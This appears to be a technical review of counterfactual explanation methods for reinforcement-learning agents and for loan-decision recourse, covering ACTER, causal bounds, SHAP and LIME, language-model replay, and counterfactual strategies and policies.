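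Lally and colleagues use the wider bounds to find the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected reward under every probability and causal model consistent with the data. In one grid-world episode, the agent had walked into a fire. With one action changed, most alternative histories avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changed, over 60% reached it. The size of the explanation therefore depends on whether the foil is avoiding the fire or reaching the goal.

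An experiment in the grid with reliable moves tested how much data the method needs by estimating bounds on a policy's value from different numbers of simulated episodes. The policy's true value was 333.

| Source of the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| 100,000 episodes | 228 | 392 | 164 |
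| 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 | 215 |

More data removes the estimation error but can't reduce the gap below 138, because the causal model is still unknown. Lally and colleagues used 100,000 episodes in most of their experiments. The resulting policies were almost as good in the worst case as those calculated from the exact probabilities, while Gumbel-max policies were worse and often underestimated how many changes were necessary. The therapy study had only 73 episodes, and bounds calculated from so few would probably be too wide to support any recommendation to a therapist.

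### Replaying an episode in a simulator

An explainer with a simulator can avoid the problem of inferring the noise if it has a record of the chance events. It resets the simulator to an earlier state, changes some actions, and plays the same chance events again. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, use this approach to explain failures such as car crashes. Their method takes the last k actions before the failure and searches for alternatives with five properties:

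- Validity: the new sequence avoids the failure when the original chance events are repeated.
- Proximity: the actions change as little as possible on average.
- Sparsity: as few actions as possible change.
- Stochastic certainty: the new sequence would probably also avoid the failure under different chance events.
- Recency: the changes come shortly before the failure.

Validity is whether a change of actions would have worked in the past episode, and stochastic certainty is how reliably it would work in similar situations in future. A farmer whose plant died may learn that more water on the first day would have saved it in that week's sunshine. If the same change would have drowned the plant in a wet week, the counterfactual is valid but poor advice. When actions are discrete, proximity is the number of changed actions divided by k, so it gives no information beyond sparsity.

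The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm like the one in RACCER-Advance, and starts with slightly altered copies of the original sequence. The resulting sequences must be valid. Among valid sequences, the algorithm favours those that no other sequence beats on all the remaining properties at once. This gives the user several options, since one driver may prefer to slow down and another to change lane.

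Gajcin and Dusparic trained one agent to drive on a simulated motorway and another to grow tomatoes. The driving agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. For 89% of the crashes, their method, ACTER, found changes to the last five actions that would have avoided the crash, compared with 53% for the best of five baselines. It found an average of 2.4 alternative action sequences per crash, and these avoided a crash in 85% of reruns with different chance events, compared with 76% for the best baseline. In the farming task, ACTER found a way to prevent the failure for all 62 dead plants, and the best baseline did so for 92%. The reported certainty for this task, meaning the share of reruns that avoid the failure, is 0 for every method, which is odd because harvesting earlier was often enough to prevent it.

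The baselines were weak. Each picked one supposedly important action, such as the one the agent was least certain about, and tried random replacements, whereas ACTER could change several of the five actions. Since the driver has only five possible actions at each step, there are 20 ways to change one action and 3,125 possible sequences. Trying them all would have shown how many of the remaining 11% of crashes were unavoidable in those five steps, and whether an evolutionary algorithm was necessary. The algorithm is more useful on the farm, where the agent chooses an amount of water ten times.

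ACTER never queries the policy, so it works for any agent or a human driver. But it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and a way to repeat the chance events. Reusing the simulator's random seed may not be enough. If a different action makes the program draw one more random number, every later event gets a different number than it did originally.

Other people's behaviour is also difficult to replay. Gajcin and Dusparic include the behaviour of the other cars among the chance events to be repeated. That is sensible for a driver who would have changed lane anyway, but a driver who braked because the agent swerved would not have braked if the agent had stayed in its lane. A faithful replay has to hold constant what influences the other drivers and let their reactions change. Even a faithful sequence may not teach people much, and in a user study ACTER's sequences did not make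 participants better at correcting failures.

### Continuous actions

Insulin doses can take any value, so counting changed actions is a poor measure of how different two treatments are. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference by

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the actual dose, a′ₜ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 1 unit to 2 therefore counts about ten times as much as raising one from 10 units to 11.

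Their method trains a new policy to maximise the total reward minus λD, where λ sets the importance of staying close to the original doses. They use TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and apply the penalty at the end of each episode. One policy can then suggest alternatives for many past episodes. A doctor can also fix the dose in certain states, such as 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and the method optimises only the other doses. In a one-hour example, it raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7 while following that rule.

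Dong and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator and a simulated lunar lander. For the lander, the method found a sequence with a higher reward than the original in about 81% of test episodes, compared with 61% for the policy that had produced those episodes. They used only 12 test episodes, though they repeated the experiment seven times.

The paper presents the method's lack of a causal model as an advantage, but without one the method doesn't hold chance events fixed. Each new trajectory starts from the original state and draws new chance events. The program generates ten trajectories per episode and counts a success if any of them beats the original, so some successes may be due to luck. The original policy's 61% success rate on this measure suggests how easily this can happen. By the definition used for counterfactual trajectories, these results are predictions of what another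 treatment could achieve from the same starting point, not of what would have happened to this patient in that hour. Such predictions are more useful than counterfactuals for planning the next hour's doses.

### Language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token, and a sampling program then picks one at random. When an agent built on the model sends a message or runs a command, some of the randomness in its action comes from this program, and the developer knows how the program works. Researchers have therefore begun to apply counterfactual inference to language models, and both papers by Lally and colleagues cite examples from 2025.

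If the developer stored the random numbers, an engineer doesn't need abduction and can change an instruction, reuse the numbers, and see what the model would have written. If nobody stored them, the engineer can use the text and the token probabilities to infer which values are possible, as with the patient. If the sampling program adds Gumbel noise to the log probabilities and picks the highest score, the Gumbel-max model describes what the code does.

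Other programs divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, and choose the token whose segment contains a random number. This leaves each token's probability unchanged, but as Kazemi and colleagues note, this kind of sampling doesn't satisfy counterfactual stability. Two agents with identical token probabilities can therefore have different counterfactuals. In this case, someone can determine which counterfactual is correct by looking up which program was running.

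The stored noise values become less meaningful once the text changes. If the altered reply has one extra word near the start, the noise that originally affected the choice between "approve" and "refuse" now affects a different part of the sentence. The replay is still exact, but it no longer compares the same decision with the same noise.

The environment is usually a bigger obstacle. Suppose an agent emails a supplier, accepts the price it receives, and loses money. Its developer can work out what the agent would have written if instructed to bargain, but can't return the supplier to the same state to see how it would have replied. From the first changed message onwards, the developer needs a model of the supplier, and the supplier's hidden noise is as uncertain as the patient's. A coding agent that works in a sealed copy of a computer system is much easier to replay, because the developer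 can restore the files and run the new commands.

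## Why model-agnostic methods lag behind those for supervised learning

Dozens of methods exist for generating counterfactual explanations of loan decisions, but far fewer exist for a robot's actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers proposing algorithms for single predictions within three years of the article by Wachter and colleagues. *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022) described "an explosion of proposals". By comparison, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 but lists only five works on counterfactual states and six on counterfactual sequences of actions.

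Even fewer methods are model-agnostic in the strict sense of using only the decision system's inputs and outputs. Of the five methods for counterfactual states, those by Olson and colleagues and by Samadi and colleagues need access to the agent's network, and RACCER needs its Q-values. GANterfactual-RL needs only recorded states and actions, and the method by Druce and colleagues tries predefined changes to the state. Three of the six works on sequences, ACTER and the two by Tsirtsis and his co-authors, do not use the policy. They explain how an outcome could have been different, regardless of who or what chose the actions.

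These counts are somewhat too low. The survey stops at 2024, and its search terms, such as "explainable" and "interpretable", can miss work on causal inference. For example, the six works on sequences don't include the Gumbel-max paper by Oberst and Sontag. Adding the missing and later works that this report describes would roughly double the total of 11, but it would still be well below the 39 papers that existed for single predictions in 2020.

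### SHAP and LIME applied to policies

Other methods from supervised learning, such as SHAP and LIME, have spread to reinforcement learning more easily. Both estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the output. The survey lists 16 works that use them to explain an agent's action, 13 with SHAP and three with LIME, although its table gives the total as 15. Researchers have applied these methods to agents that control traffic lights, heating systems and, in emergencies, power grids.

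LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the actual state and runs the policy on each to get an action. It then fits a linear model to these actions, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the explanation. Suppose LIME varies the delivery robot's slip risk between 5% and 15% and the length of the long route between 8 and 10 steps. The robot takes the short route every time, so all the coefficients are zero. LIME finds an influence only if some copies differ enough from the original to change the action.

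SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. One starts with a baseline input and sets its features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is set, averaged over all possible orders.

Suppose the robot moves to a building where the slip risk is 20% and the long route takes 7 steps. The short route now has an expected cost of 8, so the robot takes the long one. The baseline is the old building, where the risk is 10%, the long route takes 9 steps, and the robot takes the short one. If only the risk changes, the robot still takes the short route, because its expected cost is 8 and the long route's is 9. The same is true if only the length changes, since the costs are then 6 and 7. The robot switches only when the second feature changes, whichever one that is, so SHAP gives each feature a value of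 0.5. A counterfactual explanation would be that the robot would take the short route if the risk were below 15%, or if the long route took 9 steps. The SHAP values don't provide either of these figures.

Gajcin and Dusparic attribute the easy transfer to the similarity between classifiers and policies, which both turn a list of features into a single output. The 16 works therefore show that querying a policy isn't the main difficulty. SHAP and LIME also query the policy about invented states that may never occur, and researchers still used them. An impossible state does less harm in SHAP and LIME, where it is one of many that contribute to an average, than in a counterfactual explanation, where the invented state is itself the explanation.

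"Model-agnostic" is a loose label even here. Five of the SHAP studies use DeepSHAP, a version that needs access to a neural network's layers.

### Realistic states without a training set

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that reinforcement learning lacks the training set that most supervised methods depend on, because an agent that learns by trial and error starts without one. With a classifier, an explainer can search the training set for counterfactuals or use it to judge whether an invented case is realistic.

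The obvious substitute is to run the policy and record the states it visits, as Huber and colleagues did. Some agents, like the blackjack agent of Yau and colleagues, learn from a fixed set of experience. But recorded states depend on the policy that produced them. The delivery robot always takes the short route, so its records contain no states from the long one. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a similar problem when an explanation is about what an agent would do with a different goal. The relevant states will be rare in records of the agent pursuing its current goal.

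Supervised methods don't always need a training set either. Sun, Aoki and Wilson (2025), in *No Dtrain*, explain classifiers of multivariate time series, such as readings from several sensors, without training data. A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly chooses a time, a feature and the size of a change, and applies the change from that time onwards. Its reward is 1 minus a penalty for distance from the original if the classifier gives the desired class, and 0 otherwise. The method returns the valid result closest to the original. On nine real-world datasets, it changed significantly fewer values, and by smaller amounts, than four other methods.

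The method can check validity without data because it can query the classifier on any input. For realism, it relies on the user, who can set permitted ranges, mark features as fixed, and write rules for how one feature affects another. Sun and colleagues also allow a detector that rejects unusual results. Their work therefore shows that an explainer can find counterfactuals without a training set, but not that it can identify realistic ones without some other source of knowledge.

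The lack of a training set is a serious obstacle only when the explainer has no simulator either. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that an environment already contains the causal rules that supervised methods usually have to get from a hand-drawn graph. If a robot's explainer reaches a new state by simulating permitted actions, that state will obey those rules. With a good simulator, an explainer for a robot therefore has an advantage in this respect over one for loan decisions.

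### Similar states and reachable states

Methods for supervised learning search for a case with similar features, but similarity doesn't guarantee that one state can be reached from the other, as the unreachable chess position showed. The exact solution would require finding the shortest path through a graph of all possible transitions, which Gajcin and Dusparic consider far too computationally demanding in large environments. In the bike-sharing system, about 250 actions are available at each step, so three steps allow more than 15 million possible action sequences.

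Loan applicants face this problem too, since even a slightly higher income may be out of their reach. Most supervised methods use similarity as a stand-in for how easily a person could make the change, and nothing in the data shows when this is wrong. In chess, the mistake is immediately obvious from the rules. Part of the gap may therefore exist because supervised methods have been held to a lower standard.

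Reachability also matters mainly when someone intends to follow the explanation as advice. Olson et al. and Huber et al. published their methods without considering reachability, so the requirement can't explain why so few others did the same.

### Consequences and chance

To answer "why not the long route?", an explainer needs information about the environment, because the policy's outputs don't show what its actions lead to. It could try to learn this from a record of past transitions, as Singh and colleagues do when they train a world model. But the record has the least information about the actions the policy avoids, which are usually the ones people ask about. If the robot takes the long route on 1 delivery in 100, a record of 500 deliveries contains about five examples of the foil. An explainer with a simulator avoids this problem because it can choose which actions to try.

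Chance causes a further difficulty, because even exact transition probabilities may not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. Supervised learning also involves uncertainty. A classifier gives the same answer to the same application, but whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan is as uncertain as whether another drug would have cured a patient. The classifier itself may also change. Verma and colleagues note that a counterfactual guarantees the desired decision only if the classifier stays the same until the person applies again, and Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a lender may change its threshold in the meantime.

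Explanations of loan decisions avoid this uncertainty because they concern only the classifier's output. An explainer for a robot can also avoid it by finding a state in which the robot would have turned left. The difficulty therefore comes from questions about consequences, which people ask more often when a system acts in the world. This difficulty helps to explain why there are few methods for counterfactual sequences, but not why there are few for counterfactual states.

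### The cost of an answer

A single query shows whether an altered loan application would succeed. Estimating the consequences of an action can take hundreds of simulated runs, or rollouts. The robot's short route costs 4 on nine trips out of ten and 24 on the tenth. The standard deviation of the cost is

20 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 6

The average over n simulated trips therefore has a standard error of 6/√n. To come within 0.5 of the true cost about 95% of the time, two standard errors must equal 0.5:

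2 × 6/√n = 0.5, so n = 576

A search that compares many foils must repeat this for each foil whose outcome depends on chance. With a planner, each foil requires a new plan instead.

Supervised methods can be slow as well. Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, observe that most methods for time series start a new search for every input. They instead train one network to generate counterfactuals for any input, using only the classifier's predictions:

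1. An autoencoder compresses the time series into a short list of numbers.
2. An "actor" network receives this list, the present class and the desired class, and produces a new list.
3. The autoencoder turns the new list back into a time series, and the classifier labels it. The reward is 1 if the label is the desired one and 0 otherwise.
4. A "critic" network learns to predict this reward. Training adjusts the actor to raise the predicted reward while keeping the new series close to the original.

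After training, the actor produces each explanation in one pass, so the time saved grows with the number of explanations. On 13 public datasets, most of its counterfactuals were valid and plausible, although they changed the series more in total than methods that alter only part of it.

GANterfactual-RL also shifts computation from search to training, so explaining policies need not require slow searches either. But a single query can check each candidate from either generator, whereas a generator of counterfactual sequences would need rollouts to judge every candidate during training. Of the two supervised methods, Li and colleagues' learns from a training set to avoid a new search for each input, while Sun and colleagues' needs no training set but searches again each time.

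### Benchmarks and shared measures

Researchers who explain single predictions can test their methods on the same public data, such as German credit records, breast cancer cases and images of handwritten digits. Guidotti compared methods on six measures, including the size of the change, stability and running time, and found none that guaranteed good results on all six. Gajcin and Dusparic found no established benchmark for counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning. Across explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 of the 238 surveyed works compared their explanations with those of another method in the field.

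Benchmarks are also harder to build for sequential decisions. Testing explanations of loan decisions requires only a classifier and a table of cases, but testing explanations of a robot's decisions requires an environment, a trained agent and a set of foils. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* identifies the lack of openly available tools as another obstacle, and its EARL library is meant to reduce that lack.

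The lack of benchmarks probably slows progress, but it is more likely a result of the small number of methods than its original cause. Verma and colleagues already had 39 papers to review two years before Guidotti's comparison. Within reinforcement learning, the survey describes a benchmark for feature-importance methods, which are much more common than counterfactual ones. Common datasets for loans haven't led to common measures either. Gajcin and Dusparic found that supervised methods calculate proximity in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

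### Indifferent to the policy, dependent on the environment

A method can work with any policy and still need a complete description of the environment. One example is Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues' method in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*. It treats a loan application as a procedure with several steps and looks for the smallest change in a client's strategy that makes a bad outcome sufficiently unlikely.

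In their example, an impatient client fills in the form without advice. In 5% of cases the client makes a mistake and never gets the loan. Otherwise the bank asks for changes half the time. The client then gives up in 70% of cases and resubmits in 30%, and the bank rejects a fifth of the resubmitted applications. The probability of ending without a loan is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411

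The client wants this to be at most 0.2. The method finds that changing one decision is enough. If the client gives up in only 14% of cases when the bank asks for changes, the probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.2) ≈ 0.198

The only information the method needs about the strategy is the probability of each action in each state, so the strategy can belong to a person, a planner or a neural network. But the method also needs every transition probability. If the bank actually asked for changes 70% of the time, the new strategy would leave a 26% chance of ending without a loan, and the advice would fail.

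The calculation is difficult because the solver must find the new action probabilities and the resulting chances of failure together, and its equations multiply these unknowns. This makes the problem nonconvex, so repeatedly improving a solution may not lead to the best one. Kobialka and colleagues nevertheless found the method practical on four real-world datasets, for models with thousands of states.

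The table orders the kinds of access that methods need, starting with the least demanding.

| Access | What it can show about the delivery robot | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Policy queries | The slip risk at which the robot's first move changes | LIME |
| Recorded states and actions | Which situations the robot meets, and what it does in them | GANterfactual-RL |
| A simulator | The average cost of always taking each route | Comparing two policies over many simulated trips |
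| A simulator that allows resets | What follows a different move from the robot's present position | RACCER, ACTER |
| Transition probabilities | The exact expected cost of each route | Kobialka and colleagues |
| A causal model | Whether the robot would have slipped on the right, given that it slipped on the left | The k-change method of Tsirtsis and colleagues |

The order is approximate. For example, ACTER needs a simulator but no policy queries. An explainer with a resettable simulator can also estimate transition probabilities by repeating actions. Repeating actions does not reveal the causal model, however often it is done, but a simulator that can replay its chance events acts as a causal model of the simulated world.

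Each kind of access also takes work to obtain. The bike-sharing researchers had to write their own function to reset the simulator, and a real street can't be reset. Policy queries are enough to check whether a counterfactual is valid for a loan decision, while most questions about the robot's alternatives need at least a simulator. This difference is probably the main technical reason for the gap.

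### Whether the gap is a matter of labels

One could reply that model-agnostic methods for sequential decisions are common but go by another name. Gajcin and Dusparic's overview classes all the contrastive methods it lists as model-agnostic, meaning they can explain any type of system. The survey of explainable reinforcement learning lists four further works that contrast an agent's action with another, and eight that use reward decomposition. With the 11 works on counterfactual states and sequences, the total is 23.

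Many of these methods do not meet the stricter definition. Reward decomposition usually relies on the agent's own Q-values, as does the method based on expected consequences. Gajcin and Dusparic also class summaries, which show users selected moments of an agent's behaviour, as model-agnostic, but note that current summary methods need the agent's value estimates.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by Sukkerd and colleagues that better fits the label "model-agnostic." It compares a policy with alternatives that no other policy can beat on every objective. For the delivery robot, it might explain that the long route would reduce the expected number of slips from 0.1 to 0 but take five more steps, and that this reduction isn't worth the extra steps under the robot's objectives. The method works without information about how the robot chose its route, but it needs a domain model to calculate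 the alternatives.

The reply is therefore right that contrastive explanations are less scarce than the counts of counterfactual methods suggest, but there is still a shortage of methods that need access only to the decision system's inputs and outputs.

### Interest, demand and open domain models

Technical obstacles can't fully explain the gap. GANterfactual-RL needs only recorded play to generate counterfactual states, and anyone with a policy and a simulator can collect that. If only five works on counterfactual states had appeared by 2024, researchers must also have had other priorities.

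Explainable reinforcement learning is newer than the explanation of classifiers and, as Gajcin and Dusparic note, has received less attention. A smaller community will produce fewer methods of every kind, but its size doesn't explain why counterfactual states are so much rarer than saliency maps, which 32 works use, or SHAP and LIME, which 16 use. The survey suggests that researchers have followed the example of classifier explanation, which usually explains either one decision or the whole model. This fits its finding that 176 works explain policies, 90 explain actions and only 13 explain sequences. Imitation doesn't explain the shortage of counterfactual states, though, because supervised learning offered plenty of counterfactual methods to imitate.

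Differences in demand may explain more. People who have been refused a loan want to know how to get a different decision, and Verma and colleagues point out that counterfactual explanations suit legal requirements to explain automated decisions. An agent that plays *Space Invaders* makes no such decisions about people. Most methods in explainable reinforcement learning serve developers and experts, according to Gajcin and Dusparic. A developer who trained an agent can read its network and Q-values, and so has little reason to accept the restrictions of a model-agnostic method. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the methods' intended users rather than from data on what people ask for. If it is right, model-agnostic methods should become more common as people come to depend on agents they can access only through a company's interface.

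Planning differs because the explainer often already has the domain model, so methods like that of Krarup and colleagues do not need access to the planner's internals. The survey treats planning as a neighbouring field and leaves such work out of its counts, so the gap for planners is much smaller than those counts suggest. Model-agnostic methods are scarcest for learned policies in environments that nobody has modelled well enough to simulate.

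## What makes an explanation actionable, and for whom

Researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations because people can act on them. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic compare such an explanation to a recipe for getting a different output, though they warn that a bad one wastes the user's time and effort. The claim that an explanation is actionable combines four premises:

1. The explanation names a difference that would change the system's output.
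2. The person can bring that difference about.
3. The wanted result would follow if they did.
4. The person can put the advice to use, given their time, knowledge and other aims.

Querying the system can confirm only the first premise. Whether the others hold depends on the world and the person, so an explanation can describe the system accurately and still be useless as advice. Research on loan decisions shows how this happens.

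### What an applicant can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model. Some features, such as age, are immutable. Others can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For a classifier f and a person with features x, the method looks for the cheapest change a:

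min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes this person can make. In one example, an applicant could get credit by having three credit cards instead of five, by reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

For linear classifiers, a solver can search every feasible action in A(x), so if it finds none that works, the person provably has no recourse. Most searches for counterfactuals can't prove this, because they may have missed an answer. Ustun and colleagues also show that even the most accurate possible classifier may leave some people without recourse. For example, if a lender requires an immutable characteristic, it will refuse anyone who lacks it, whatever else they change.

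The proof depends on A(x), the set of allowed changes, which someone has to specify. If A(x) allows an income to rise from $50,000 to $1 million, many people will formally have recourse that they can't use in practice.

### Changing a feature and acting in the world

Even when an applicant can change a feature, the change may affect other features. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a person who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves the loan if

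salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their salary to five times their balance, and approves those who score at least $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000 and is rejected. The usual explanations would be that the lender would have approved them with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is enough for approval. The salary explanation implies a raise of $25,000 because it holds the balance fixed.

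The calculation uses the same three steps as a counterfactual trajectory. The present balance is $2,500 more than 30% of the salary (abduction). The salary becomes $85,000 (intervention), and the balance becomes 30% of the new salary plus the same $2,500 (prediction). Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the intervention that requires the least effort, rather than the altered application closest to the original.

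Karimi and colleagues tested this on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the conventional advice was to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the conventional advice required 39% more effort on average with one classifier and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the causal equations they fitted to the data being right.

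Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. If a rice farmer moves a paddy 100 metres uphill, the temperature may fall by 1°C, and the yield may not improve as predicted. Advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation is sure to work only if the features the person changes don't affect other features.

This shows that a counterfactual explanation is not yet a recommendation. It doesn't refute Wachter and colleagues, who described their explanations as statements about a system's "beliefs", which need not match reality. The causal alternative is limited because it needs a complete causal model with no hidden common causes. The salary example also leaves out time. If the extra $3,000 comes out of a year's pay, the applicant has to wait a year for it.

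### Advice that a person can't use

Telling a loan applicant to "increase your income" gives them a goal but leaves them to choose the action. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that they could ask for a raise, work more hours or change jobs. Changing jobs resets the length of employment, which the lender may also consider, and an explanation that mentions only income leaves this out.

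The usual distance measures also reveal little about effort. Based on one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count as equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's data might put the figure at $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, it is better to wait. Someone who needs the loan now and can quickly find a better-paid job needs the advice about income.

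The advice may also conflict with a person's other aims. Staying in a job to qualify for a loan could mean turning down a job with better health insurance. The lender would have to know a lot about applicants' lives to account for this, and Barocas and colleagues object that collecting this information would itself reduce people's autonomy. The method in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) needs less information. The person chooses between a few options at a time, and the method uses these choices to estimate which changes they would find difficult.

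### Routes, chance and delay

People differ in how much guidance they want. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), about half of the participants preferred explanations that recommended specific actions, 26% preferred more general recommendations, and 24% preferred to hear only what the altered application would look like.

Sequential recourse gives an applicant a series of actions to take in order. *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models* (Verma, Hines and Dickerson, 2021) models the applicant's situation as a Markov decision process. The state is the applicant's features, and each action changes one of them. Reaching a state that the classifier approves earns a high reward, and each step carries a penalty. In one example, neither age nor education can decrease, and moving up one level of education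 has a 50% chance of also moving the person into the next age group.

Suppose age and education each have three levels, the applicant starts at the bottom of both, and the lender approves only people at the top of both. An applicant who waits to reach the top age group before studying needs four steps, two of waiting and two of study. An applicant who studies first also moves up an average of one age group while studying, so needs only three steps on average. The order of actions affects how long recourse takes, but most recourse methods return an unordered set of actions, as *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* notes.

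Chance affects each step, so the best advice is a policy rather than a fixed list of steps. A 25-year-old cleaner who studies for a degree might finish at 28 or 29 and then earn 60,000 or 80,000. People may also complete only part of a step and need new advice, a problem that *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) calls "iterative partial fulfillment". A policy can give that advice because it covers the state the person has reached. People can also overshoot, as with a model Barocas and colleagues describe that favours applicants with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more.

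The system may change while a person is following the advice. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that improving a debt-to-income ratio can take months, during which inflation or an updated classifier can make the advice useless or even harmful. In its experiments, even methods designed to be robust failed more often as the trend in the data grew stronger. When applicants compete for limited places, advice can also fail because many of them follow it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes candidates who follow the advice, raise their scores to about 0.51 and are still rejected. Its method accounts for how recommendations change the applicant pool and aims to give advice that stays valid for a chosen period.

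Barocas and colleagues describe a legal remedy, proposed by Wachter and colleagues, that treats the explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender has to grant the loan even if its model has changed. This would guarantee the loan without anyone having to predict how the model will change, but a lender with a limited number of loans can't make the same promise to everyone.

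In all this work, the system being explained is still a classifier that makes one decision about an application. The sequence consists of the applicant's actions, and the policy that Verma and colleagues train is part of the explainer. When the decision system itself acts repeatedly, its actions affect what people can do next. A refused applicant can spend a year preparing to apply again, but a patient whose treatment a policy chooses every week has only a week between decisions.

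### Counterfactual strategies

Many procedures fall between these cases because the person and the institution take turns. The loan procedure studied by Kobialka and colleagues is one example. A client's strategy σ gives the probability of each action in each state. The method looks for the closest strategy σ′ that keeps the probability of an unwanted outcome t below a limit γ:

min d(σ, σ′), subject to Pr(t under σ′) ≤ γ

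The distance d is the sum of the number of states in which the strategy changes, the average change over all states, and the largest change. The change in one state is half the sum of the absolute differences in its action probabilities. In the loan example, the impatient client's chance of giving up fell from 70% to 14%. That is a change of 0.56 in one of the client's four decision states, so the distance is 1 + 0.14 + 0.56 = 1.7.

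A better strategy than the closest one is to consult an adviser before applying. The bank then accepts 90% of applications immediately, so the client's chance of ending without a loan would be at most 10%, half the limit. However, the impatient client would have to change two decisions completely, first by consulting and then by applying instead of quitting. The distance would be 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, so the method selects the closer strategy. That choice makes sense if habits are hard to change, but not if the consultation is a short phone call.

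The advice to give up in 14% of cases is also odd for a client who applies only once. That client should resubmit the form, which lowers the chance of ending without a loan to 14.5%. The percentage would probably be more useful to a bank that wants to know how much its clients' behaviour would have to change.

Kobialka and colleagues say that their strategies are actionable by construction, because the method changes only actions that the model assigns to the user. Whether a strategy is actionable in practice therefore depends on whether the model assigns those actions correctly. In an example from a bank's records, changing the strategy in two states reduces the probability of a bad outcome from 64% to 9%, partly by making a follow-up call about the loan offer more likely. If the bank's staff make those calls, the client can't follow this advice.

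The method took at most about five seconds per problem on records from two loan procedures and a service that tests programming skills. Music-streaming records gave much larger models. With 10% of those records, the solver ran out of time on only 2 of 1,100 problems, but with half or more, it did so on every nontrivial problem. The initial strategies in these tests were random, so the results measure the method's speed, not whether real clients could follow its advice. Kobialka and colleagues leave that question to future work, along with the possibility that a bank might change its behaviour in response.

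### Three kinds of user

Whether an explanation is actionable also depends on who receives it. If a delivery robot takes the long route when the slip risk is above 25%, a caretaker can lower the risk by mopping the floor, but the person waiting for the parcel can't.

| User | What they can change | Explanation that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Someone subject to the decisions | Their own circumstances and actions | A route made up of steps they can take, with its chance of success |
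| An operator | The system's next action, and sometimes its goals and limits | A comparison of what will follow from the system's action and from the alternative |
| A developer | Rewards, constraints, training and the policy itself | The agent's own estimates, and patterns of behaviour over many episodes |

An operator usually needs a prefactual, such as the water levels that Kim and colleagues' tool predicts for each pump setting. A counterfactual state is much less useful if the operator can't produce it. An operator who can set goals may also benefit from knowing that a robot would avoid wet floors if the penalty for slipping were 60, but only if the system lets the operator change that penalty, as many planners do.

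A developer can change almost anything, so the difficulty is knowing what to change. A single decision may not reveal the fault. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of all requests. Playing the song may be fine on any one occasion, so an explanation of a single choice would miss the problem.

### Counterfactual policies

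A developer can also ask for the smallest change to a policy that would make it perform better or worse by a given amount. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, find this "counterfactual policy" by solving

min over π: |J(π) − R*| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, R* is the target return and π₀ is the original policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and k weights this divergence.

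Suppose a partly trained delivery robot chooses equally often between a short route with a cost of 6 and a long route with a cost of 9, so its average cost is 7.5. A developer asks for the closest policy with an average cost of 6.6. That policy takes the long route 20% of the time, since 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.6. With k = 1, the formula gives exactly this policy. With k = 2, it gives a policy that takes the long route 23% of the time, at an average cost of 6.70, because the penalty for moving further from the old policy outweighs the remaining gap.

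To prevent this, Deshmukh and colleagues regularly replace π₀ with the latest policy. The search then reaches its target, but the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original policy, so the result may not be the smallest possible change.

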